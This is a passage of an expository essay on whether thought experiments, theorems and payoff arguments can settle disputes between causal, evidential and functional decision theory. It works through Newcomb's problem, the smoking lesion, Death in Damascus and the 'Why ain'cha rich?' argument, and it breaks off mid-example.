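# Can empirical or formal evidence settle disputes in normative decision theory?

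## The theories in dispute and how a fact could bear on them

Normative decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and values, when it does not know for certain what its choice will bring about. Philosophers, economists and statisticians disagree about some of its basic principles. Their best-known disagreement concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sees no consensus on it after more than fifty years of debate. People on every side have offered evidence, including mathematical proofs, computer tournaments and laboratory experiments. Whether such evidence could settle anything depends on the content of the theories and on how, if at all, a fact can support a claim about what one ought to do.

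Descriptive decision theory is a separate subject. It concerns the choices people are disposed to make, where the normative theory concerns the choices they ought to be disposed to make; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) draws the line in those terms. A theory can fail at one job and still be right for the other. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, predicts many real decisions badly, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* this leaves open whether people should follow it. Plenty of people get long division wrong, after all, and nobody revises arithmetic on that account. (Whether choosing is like arithmetic in this respect is one of the things in dispute.)

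### Expected utility

Suppose a woman is about to take a long walk and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. If she takes the umbrella she will be dry but encumbered. If she leaves it she will be either wet or dry and free. Let these outcomes have utilities of 5, 0 and 10, where a utility is a number for how much she prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

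- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

If she ought to maximise expected utility, she ought to take the umbrella. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which then changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Utilities must therefore represent more than a ranking, because the size of the gaps between them affects the advice. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the advice.

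Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, but in many decisions the act affects which state of the world comes about. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would rather not have studied, and that she should therefore not study. She mistakenly ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing. In Schwarz's version, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, and studying has the higher expected utility (0.1 against −0.6, on his scale). She needs the probability of passing *if* she takes each option, and much of the trouble in decision theory comes from how to interpret that "if".

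### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor has now left, and the agent knows all of this.

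| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on one's choosing it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let utility be proportional to money. Then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
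- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

On EDT the agent should take one box, and it is not close.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability for a full box whichever act is under consideration. Call it *x*:

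- One box: $1,000,000*x*
- Both boxes: $1,001,000*x* + $1,000(1 − *x*) = $1,000,000*x* + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whether *x* is 0.01 or 0.99. The agent can see this from the table without using any probabilities, since the lower row is $1,000 better in each column. This is an instance of causal dominance, the principle that one should take an option that does better in every state one's choice cannot affect.

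How good does the predictor have to be before the two theories part? Let *p* be the probability that the forecast matches the act, whichever act it is. EDT favours one box when

$1,000,000*p* > $1,001,000(1 − *p*) + $1,000*p*

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*, so the condition is 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. A predictor barely more accurate than a coin toss can meet this condition, so the problem remains even if near-perfect prediction of human choices is far-fetched. However, *p* is the agent's own probability that the forecast is correct, given what she does. She can base *p* on the predictor's record with other people only if she has no reason to think she is an exception.

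### What each theory supposes

Decision theorists agree that taking one box in Newcomb's problem does not put money into it. They can agree on every other physical fact of the case and still disagree about what an agent should suppose when she considers an act.

Under EDT, she supposes that she has *learned* she will perform the act. Formally, the probability of a state given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. Supposing the act in this way changes the probability of everything correlated with it, including a forecast made yesterday.

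On CDT she supposes that the act alone is different, along with whatever it causes, and holds everything else fixed. Philosophers have spelled this out in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. Robert Stalnaker, and after him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used the probability of a conditional: "if I were to take one box, it would contain a million". Because the act does not influence the forecast, that probability is simply the probability that the box is full. David Lewis instead listed the possible hypotheses *K* about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her act, and averaged over them:

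EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*K* and *A*)

These versions give the same advice in any case that meets their background assumptions. Their contrast with EDT is familiar in statistics. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes it as the difference between E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among agents who in fact do *a*, and E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*.

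Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but it makes no sense to imagine them correctly showing different sums. Likewise, the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so when the agent supposes that her procedure yields "one box", she must suppose that the model yields it too. Her expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as on EDT.

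EDT and FDT disagree where a correlation has some other source. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading of EDT, an agent should refrain from smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. On CDT and FDT, she should smoke because the lesion neither results from her choice nor contains a model of it.

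FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. But if a procedure in fact yields "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it yields "both" means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, though they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". That seems to understate the problem, because what FDT recommends depends on which other facts change with the output. Without a rule for determining this, two people could both follow FDT and reach different answers about the same case.

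The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same disagreement with no predictor in sight. Two players, who cannot communicate, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In the one-shot version there is no later round in which to reward or punish. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
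| First defects | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player earns $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do far better if both cooperate. The first player's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's cooperation in place of the full box. Suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they reason alike. According to CDT, each should defect, which leaves them with $1,000 apiece, while according to EDT and FDT, each should cooperate, which leaves them with $1 million apiece.

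The likeness need not be perfect. In Schwarz's version, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. If a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will do as she does, her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses, so on EDT she should stay silent. The same holds for any confidence above two thirds. This threshold is well above 50.05% because the gain from confessing is larger relative to what is at stake.

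### Two disputes

CDT, EDT and FDT all evaluate acts by expected utility, but their defenders disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote with approval, located the disagreement in "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

A second dispute is over whether to judge an act by the average utility of its outcomes once their probabilities are settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Lara Buchak's entry on the rivals to expected utility theory, divides that theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. Critics have attacked each part, citing infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

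Risk aversion is the clearest example of what is in dispute. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Expected utility theory easily accounts for this, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. But a coin toss between outcomes whose *utilities* are 0 and 10 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximiser must be indifferent between the toss and a sure 5. Buchak has defended a rule on which an agent may start from the worst outcome and add the possible gain multiplied by a function of its probability. If that function squares the probability, the toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and the agent will much prefer the sure 5. Defenders of expected utility theory consider such an agent irrational.

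The two disputes need different evidence. One-boxers and two-boxers both take averages, so Newcomb's problem, as usually argued, does not bear on whether averaging is right. The Allais choices are a pattern of preferences between lotteries that conflicts with expected utility theory. They involve no predictor and do not help decide between CDT and EDT.

### From a fact to an "ought"

Hume's law, named after a passage in David Hume's *Treatise* (1739), holds that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. For example, if a thousand people faced Newcomb's problem and every one-boxer left with a million, it would not logically follow that one ought to one-box.

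In this simple form, the law has counterexamples. Charles Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, retells a famous one by Arthur Prior. The premise that the English commonly drink tea entails that either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If this weaker claim is normative, the law fails. If it is not, the law still fails, because the claim and the non-normative premise that the English do *not* commonly drink tea together entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

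Russell proved a repaired version of the law. Her proof keeps the descriptive facts fixed and varies which possible worlds count as ideal, which can change whether a normative sentence is true but not whether a descriptive one is. If the premises can stay true while the conclusion becomes false, they don't entail it. The proof allows exceptions where the premises guarantee the conclusion however the ideals vary, as with Prior's tea-drinkers. Another exception comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that if nobody can do something, it is not the case that anybody ought to do it. The law remains controversial, and *How to Prove Hume's Law* lists both Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe among its defenders and its critics, for different works.

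Adding a theorem to a list of descriptive premises, like adding an observation, cannot produce a conclusion that depends on the ideals, because mathematical truths hold whatever the ideals may be. Facts can still be relevant. Pigden points out that the same style of proof blocks the step from particular cases to a general law, and from the past to the future, and nobody infers that general laws are neither true nor false. Scientists still collect observations, relying on further assumptions about how observations support laws. A decision theorist likewise needs a further premise to connect facts to a normative conclusion.

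Such a premise can be called a bridge principle. In the philosophy of logic, John MacFarlane uses this term for premises that link facts about what follows from what to norms for belief, but it applies equally well to any premise that links a fact or a theorem to a claim about what one ought to do. Bridge principles are easy to get wrong, even when they seem obvious. Gilbert Harman objected to the principle that one ought to believe whatever one's beliefs imply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* recounts, he argued that someone who notices an absurd implication of her beliefs may do better to give up one of them. Logic establishes that the beliefs and the denial of the implication cannot all be true, but not which of them to drop.

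Betting is a simple case from decision theory. Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. If he will pay 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on any proposition he believes to that degree, a bookmaker can sell him both bets for $1.20. Exactly one bet pays out, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The loss follows from arithmetic and the assumption about how he bets. The conclusion that he ought not to have such beliefs also requires a principle like "a rational agent does not accept a sure loss". *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates the three ingredients: an account of how beliefs lead to decisions, a theorem, and a norm that it is irrational to make decisions of a certain bad kind (here, ones that guarantee a loss) when one could avoid them. The theorem is beyond dispute, so a critic can attack only the other two.

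Each kind of evidence in the two disputes, from verdicts about imagined cases to polls of experts, needs its own bridge principle, and will persuade only people who have reason to accept that principle. Hardly anyone rejects the principle that one shouldn't walk into an avoidable sure loss. But two-boxers deny that the rational act is the one whose takers end up richest, which is the principle that would turn the thousand cases above into an argument for one-boxing. Similarly, Guala (2001), in *The logic of normative falsification*, reconstructs the quarrel between Maurice Allais and the defenders of expected utility, and argues that a controversy over what rationality is and how to justify a normative theory played a crucial part in making the Allais choices count as evidence against the theory.

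## Verdicts about imagined cases

Most arguments between causal and evidential decision theorists start from a described choice and a judgement about what the chooser ought to do. Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), a draft of a paper he published in 2007, is unusually explicit about how such judgements are used as evidence. Egan describes a case and asks readers to set aside their theoretical commitments and imagine themselves in it. He then argues, roughly, that the correct theory of rational decision endorses no irrational act, but CDT endorses an irrational act in this case, so CDT is not the correct theory.

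Anyone can calculate whether a theory endorses an act. The claim that the act is irrational is harder to check, because its main support is that the act seems irrational to people who have thought about the case. The argument therefore needs the bridge principle that considered verdicts are a reliable guide to what is rational.

Philosophers generally use verdicts about imagined cases within reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit together. A firm verdict can count against a principle, but few philosophers treat verdicts as infallible, and they may give one up if it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

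### Cases against EDT

In Egan's version of the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion and not the smoking causes cancer, Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. To put illustrative numbers on it, let smoking be worth 10 to her and cancer −100, and let her probability of cancer be 0.4 if she learns that she smokes and 0.1 if she learns that she doesn't. On EDT:

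- Smoke: 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −30
- Refrain: −0.1 × 100 = −10

So on EDT she should refrain. On CDT she uses the same probability of cancer, *c*, for both acts. Smoking then has an expected utility of 10 − 100*c* and refraining has −100*c*, so she should smoke. Egan thinks she clearly should smoke, and he repeats David Lewis's complaint that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Evidentialists reply with the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion works by giving Susan a craving. She can notice the craving before she decides, and once she has, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT also recommends smoking. The case counts against EDT only if Susan is unsure of her own desires, which is odd to stipulate.

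Partly for this reason, Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a different case, XOR blackmail. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to ask her for $1,000. The letter explains that he has sent it because exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. On EDT:

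- Pay: −$1,000, since paying would show that she has no termites
- Refuse: −$1,000,000, since refusing would show that she has them

On CDT, the probability of termites, *t*, is the same whether she pays or refuses. Refusing costs her $1,000,000*t* on average and paying costs $1,000 more, so she should refuse. FDT also implies that she should refuse, because her decision procedure's output affects when such letters arrive but not whether the house has termites. The tickle defence does not apply because no craving is involved.

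The original version, in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), is about an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. If the blackmailer always runs this scheme, an agent that pays will receive the demand whenever there is no scandal, so it expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million.

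This seems to be the stronger of the two cases against EDT. Even so, Soares and Levinstein expect some readers to feel tempted to pay, and hope the temptation will fade once those readers have read about FDT. If it fades for that reason, the verdict against paying no longer independently supports FDT.

### Cases against CDT

Allan Gibbard and William Harper told the story of Death in Damascus in 1978, in the paper that also introduced CDT. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes it in full. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him the next day. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death's appointment book is written weeks ahead from reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in.

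Soares and Levinstein supply numbers. The man values his life at $1,000, the journey costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. On EDT he should stay, because he will die in either city and staying is cheaper. On CDT the answer depends on *s*, his confidence that he will stay, which is also his confidence that Death will be in Damascus:

- Stay: $1,000(1 − *s*)
- Flee: $1,000*s* − $1

If *s* is 0.9, fleeing has an expected value of $899 and staying has one of $100. But once he expects to flee, he also expects to find Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. The two options are equally good only when *s* is 0.5005. On the version of CDT that Soares and Levinstein consider, *s* settles at that value and he in effect tosses a coin, so about half the time he pays a dollar to die in Aleppo.

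Losing a dollar is a weak objection to CDT, but a variant by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, makes the problem clearer. Travel is now free, and for $1 the man can buy a truly random coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. If he buys it and lets it choose the city, he has an even chance of living, so on EDT buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth nothing. On CDT, one of the two cities must be at least 50% likely to be free of Death, so going there without the coin is worth at least $500. He should therefore keep his dollar, even though he will then certainly die. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin. They call the verdicts in such cases "probative data" and take them to be less contested than verdicts about Newcomb's problem.

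Egan's best-known case is the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, assigns a utility of −90 to pressing as a psychopath, 10 to pressing as a non-psychopath and 0 to leaving the button alone. If *p* is Paul's present probability of being a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected utility of

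−90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 100*p*

which is positive whenever *p* is below 0.1. So if Paul starts out fairly sure of his own sanity, CDT endorses pressing. On EDT, pressing is worth about −90, since it would all but prove that he is a psychopath, and he should refrain. Egan reports that some people lack a clear intuition about a companion case, in which a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, but that "pretty much everyone" has one about the button.

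Armendt, replying to the companion case and others like it, argues that Egan has misapplied CDT. An agent following CDT should use her current beliefs, which change as she deliberates. As Paul leans towards pressing, *p* rises past 0.1 and CDT recommends refraining, but as he then leans towards refraining, *p* falls and CDT recommends pressing. On Armendt's account, Egan's intuition comes from arbitrarily stopping after one step of this deliberation, so it has "doubtful reliability".

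That seems right about what CDT recommends at each moment, but it doesn't remove the conflict. When *p* reaches exactly 0.1, the options tie, and Armendt advises picking either. CDT still permits pressing, which Egan's readers judged irrational.

### Betting on the past

Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that determinism alone creates a problem for CDT, without lesions or predictors. In his example, Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, but that she still acts freely. Billy offers her a choice of two bets on *P*, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determined that she would now take Bet 2.

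| | *P* true | *P* false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot affect the world of 10 million BC, so on CDT she gives *P* the same probability, *p*, whichever bet she considers. Bet 1 is worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11*p* − 10, so on CDT she should take Bet 1. But she knows beforehand that *P* is false if she takes Bet 1, which loses her a dollar, and true if she takes Bet 2, which wins her a dollar. On EDT she should therefore take Bet 2. Ahmed's argument includes, as a separate "normative premise", that the correct advice to Suzie is to take Bet 2.

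Causal decision theorists can resist that premise. Bet 1 pays more in both columns, just as two-boxing does. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against the challenge from determinism and stresses that laws of nature have the status of predictors. Someone willing to two-box against a perfect predictor may also be willing to take Bet 1. To many others, accepting a certain loss when a certain gain is on offer seems to be a mistake that no decision theory should permit.

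Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts Ahmed's verdict and also thinks CDT is right about many versions of Newcomb's problem. He thinks CDT goes wrong when it requires Suzie to imagine an act that the past and the laws rule out, because she must then imagine a small miracle. He proposes that a chooser hold fixed every fact her decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all those facts. The calculation reduces to EDT if she is certain that those facts determine her act, and to CDT if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two.

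The proposal has drawbacks. It makes the choice between one box and two depend on one's beliefs about determinism, and it implies that a convinced determinist should always take one box. Kment also has to give up the general form of the dominance principle behind two-boxing, and he leaves Egan's cases for later work.

One of his own examples, a variant of a case of Ahmed's, shows reflective equilibrium at work. A chooser must assert or deny a proposed law *L*, and all she cares about is telling the truth. She has three hypotheses:

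- *L* is true and determines that she will deny it (60%).
- *L* is true and determines that she will assert it (10%).
- *L* is false and nothing determines what she will do (30%).

On Kment's theory, when she assesses asserting *L*, she discards the hypothesis on which she cannot assert it, which has probability 60%. *L* is true in 10% of the remaining 40%, so she would be right with probability 10/40, or 1/4. When she assesses denying *L*, she discards the 10% in which she cannot deny it, and she would be right with probability 30/90, or 1/3. The theory therefore implies that she should deny something she considers 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this "plausible on reflection". Ahmed's principles and EDT support asserting *L*. A reader who finds denial absurd can fairly count that against Kment's theory, though it is hard to say how much weight anyone's first reaction to such an intricate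 case deserves.

### How far to trust the verdicts

If considered verdicts track what is rational, people who have considered a case carefully ought to agree about it more often than not. On Newcomb's problem they do not. Wedgwood says of one-boxing that "leaving money on the table is just foolish", while Soares and Levinstein take one box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, hold that EDT is indeed flawed but that Newcomb's problem fails to show it. (How opinion divides overall is a matter for surveys, which raise their own difficulties.)

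The verdicts also do not divide neatly by theory. Ahmed, one of CDT's sharpest critics, defends it against Egan's cases. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's don't either. In *Push the Button* (2012), he goes further and rejects the intuition about Egan-type cases by appeal to transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefer *A* to *C*. If the intuition were correct, he argues, preferences in another case would have to violate transitivity, and he considers such a violation untenable.

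Some disagreement arises because people fill in a sketchy case differently. In a forum thread, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, one participant distinguishes a gene correlated with the *preference* for smoking from one correlated with the *decision* to smoke, and argues that the second version has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT can treat the Psychopath Button in several ways. Paul's decision procedure determines whether he is a psychopath if being one just is being disposed to press such buttons, but not if it is an underlying condition that influences his acts. Death's warning also needs more detail. According to an Alignment Forum page on *Death in Damascus*, Death cannot give true warnings to everyone who is about to die, because some people would escape if warned.

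More detail does not help if the case is too strange to judge. The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes the cases that separate EDT from CDT as "hazardous places to deploy our raw intuitions", because readers of Newcomb's problem must treat a choice as free while assuming that it is predictable. Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* offers causal decision theorists a similar defence. A character called Causey puts a finger in a peculiar kind of electrical outlet, and the dialogue suggests that this looks silly because readers picture an ordinary outlet. It also includes the reply that doing this with an ordinary outlet is silly because people who do it usually get shocked and people who refrain don't, which is equally true of the peculiar outlets. High stakes may also distort judgement. Armendt remarks that the outcomes could be small prizes instead of murder and early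 death. A verdict that disappeared with that change would be poor evidence.

Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, infinitely many theories would fit any finite list of them, including a "theory" that simply repeats the list. Wedgwood says he designed his theory to stay as close as possible to CDT while accommodating Egan's cases. It compares the options within each state of the world and weights the results by probabilities conditional on the choice. He also defends using those probabilities with an argument about belief. A man might have excellent evidence that it is raining and that he does not believe it is, yet he would be irrational to believe both, since believing them would make one of them false. Wedgwood concludes that the probability relevant to a belief is conditional on one's holding it, and that choices work in a similar way. Independent support of this sort, or success with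 cases the theorist did not have in mind, supports a theory more than another match with the original list does.

Decision theorists who dropped the stories and argued from principles alone would still need something to judge the principles by, and some use imagined cases for that too. Ahmed has defended the principle that, of two bets with equal payoffs on matters beyond one's influence, one should take the bet more likely to win. Kment rejects it because of a case much like Suzie's, a bet on the past in which following the principle means betting that one will not do what one is doing. One of the main arguments for causal dominance, which goes back to Nozick, also relies on a verdict about an imagined case. The reader imagines knowing what is in the opaque box, notices that she would then take both boxes whatever she had seen, and defers to that better-informed self.

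## Who ends up richer in Newcomb's problem

One-boxers have an argument that seems not to depend on anyone's verdict about the case, which is that they leave with more money. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, named it after their taunt to two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, gave it a more careful form, which Weatherson (2024) quotes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* and which runs roughly as follows:

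1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So in Newcomb's problem CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box because one-boxers get higher returns on average. Two-boxers don't dispute the averages. As Wells remarks in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, nobody has to run an experiment to find them, because they follow from the description of the case. But the conclusion also depends on the principle that foreseeably better average returns indicate the rational act.

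The principle works well in ordinary cases. Wells imagines a box that holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin toss. A player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Over many rounds, players who take it for free gain an average of $1,000 a round, while those who pay lose an average of $2,000 because they choose badly.

The principle's meaning is less clear in Newcomb's problem. If the average return on an act is the average payoff given that one performs it, then it is the act's expected utility on EDT, and the principle amounts to EDT itself, which two-boxers will not grant. Wells therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, supposedly because EDT gives better advice.

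### Better options

Two-boxers instead attribute the difference to the predictor, who made more money available to the one-boxers. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes, and a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing if she had taken only the opaque box. So each two-boxer got as much as she could. Gibbard and Harper gave this reply in 1978, and Lewis and Joyce later endorsed it.

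Wells describes a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box only if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, although each leaves $1,000 behind. Even according to evidential decision theory, they should take both boxes, because a player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice.

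Because of this last detail, a one-boxer can accept the verdict on Bluecomb and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. There, she does not know what the predictor forecast, and her choice is her best evidence about it.

The same impasse arises when both boxes are transparent. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, the one-boxer Erica and the two-boxer Chloe recall such a game. Erica saw an empty box and took both. Fred saw a million dollars, took only that box, and finished richer than Erica, who still agrees that he was wrong to leave the $1,000. Chloe asks why Erica's riches are evidence of rationality and Fred's are not. Erica answers that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

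Lewis regretfully decided that the claim that a predictor can reward irrationality in advance is part of two-boxing doctrine, not something everyone should accept. One-boxers can consistently deny it: "So it's a standoff." They hold that nobody can be sure, when choosing, that the irrational act will have been rewarded in advance and the rational act will not. If a player were sure of that, the supposedly irrational act would have the higher expected utility on EDT, and one-boxers would call it rational.

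Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, uses a thought experiment about free will to argue against the idea that two-boxers lacked an opportunity. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in his brain to detect a signal that always precedes a decision to vote for McCain. If the signal appeared, Black would make Jones choose Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. People who use such cases usually hold that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

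Ahmed then changes what the machine's buttons do. The first pays $1,000 and the second pays nothing, but if the chip detects the signal that always precedes pressing the second button, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses the first and gets $1,000. He had an opportunity to press the second button and, by the reasoning of the voting case, no opportunity to press it without getting the million. So he had an opportunity to get the million.

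A two-boxer can answer that Jones could have voted for McCain, since the chip had detected nothing and Black was not going to interfere. Ahmed allows for this answer and claims only that someone who denies that Jones had this opportunity cannot also excuse two-boxers on the grounds that they lacked theirs. This is a constraint, but a two-boxer with no stake in the free-will debate can easily accept that Jones had the opportunity.

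### Wealth held and wealth created

Erica asks how long-run wealth is connected to rationality if, as two-boxers claim, it doesn't indicate rationality. Gallow has Chloe try several answers before settling on the wealth a choice *creates*. Chloe measures this by taking the long-run wealth she would expect given her choice and subtracting what the alternative would have brought her with the same box contents. By this measure, two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. Chloe compares one-boxers to an heir whose fortune doesn't prove that he invests well.

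Erica suggests comparing a player's fortune before and after the game instead, which would credit her with the million. Chloe replies with a version in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account a day early, and the player, who may not check the account, decides only whether to take the $1,000. Erica would decline it there too, so her fortune would not change during the game, though the two versions seem alike in every way that matters.

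Sometimes every option squanders money. In another game, the predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player to leave shut, and he is right 80% of the time. Whichever door she opens, she gets $20 on average, while the other door would have given her an average of $80. Each choice therefore squanders $60. Chloe proposes that an act is irrational only if it squanders more than the alternative does, so either choice is permissible by her criterion.

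Gallow uses two envelopes to show a drawback of the criterion. Envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expects the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

| | Average winnings | What the other envelope would have brought | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe must take X, so she ends up with half as much as Erica. She accepts this and holds that being rational can leave someone poorer. Erica insists that she can take credit for the million in Newcomb's problem because leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that the million is there. Chloe would give her credit only for what she causes. So Gallow does give two-boxers a link between rationality and riches, but only someone who already thinks causally about choice has much reason to adopt it.

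### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

Lewis had looked for a case in which the taunt could be used against one-boxers, and found none. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and that standard EDT breaks this rule while standard CDT does not. He also describes a betting case in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the player bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

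If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet brings $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet $2. On EDT she should therefore always bet on the Red Sox, which loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1). Arntzenius took CDT to recommend always betting on the Yankees, which gains an average of 70 cents a game.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells, who also wants to refute EDT, agrees that the case fails. Before the announcement, EDT favours the Yankees as well. After it, those who bet on the Red Sox do better than those who bet on the Yankees, both among players told they will win and among players told they will lose. They look worse only when the two groups are combined. A causalist, moreover, will not always bet on the Yankees.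 If she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she must also expect the Red Sox to win, which gives her a reason to switch.

Wells's own case returns to the box with a cheque or an invoice, where a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. The player may again take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. This time a predictor has forecast which she will do, and has set a light accordingly:

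| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque for $6,000 | light on | on or off by coin toss |
| Invoice for $4,000 | on or off by coin toss | light off |

She can look at the light first, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that she looks. On EDT, the options are worth:

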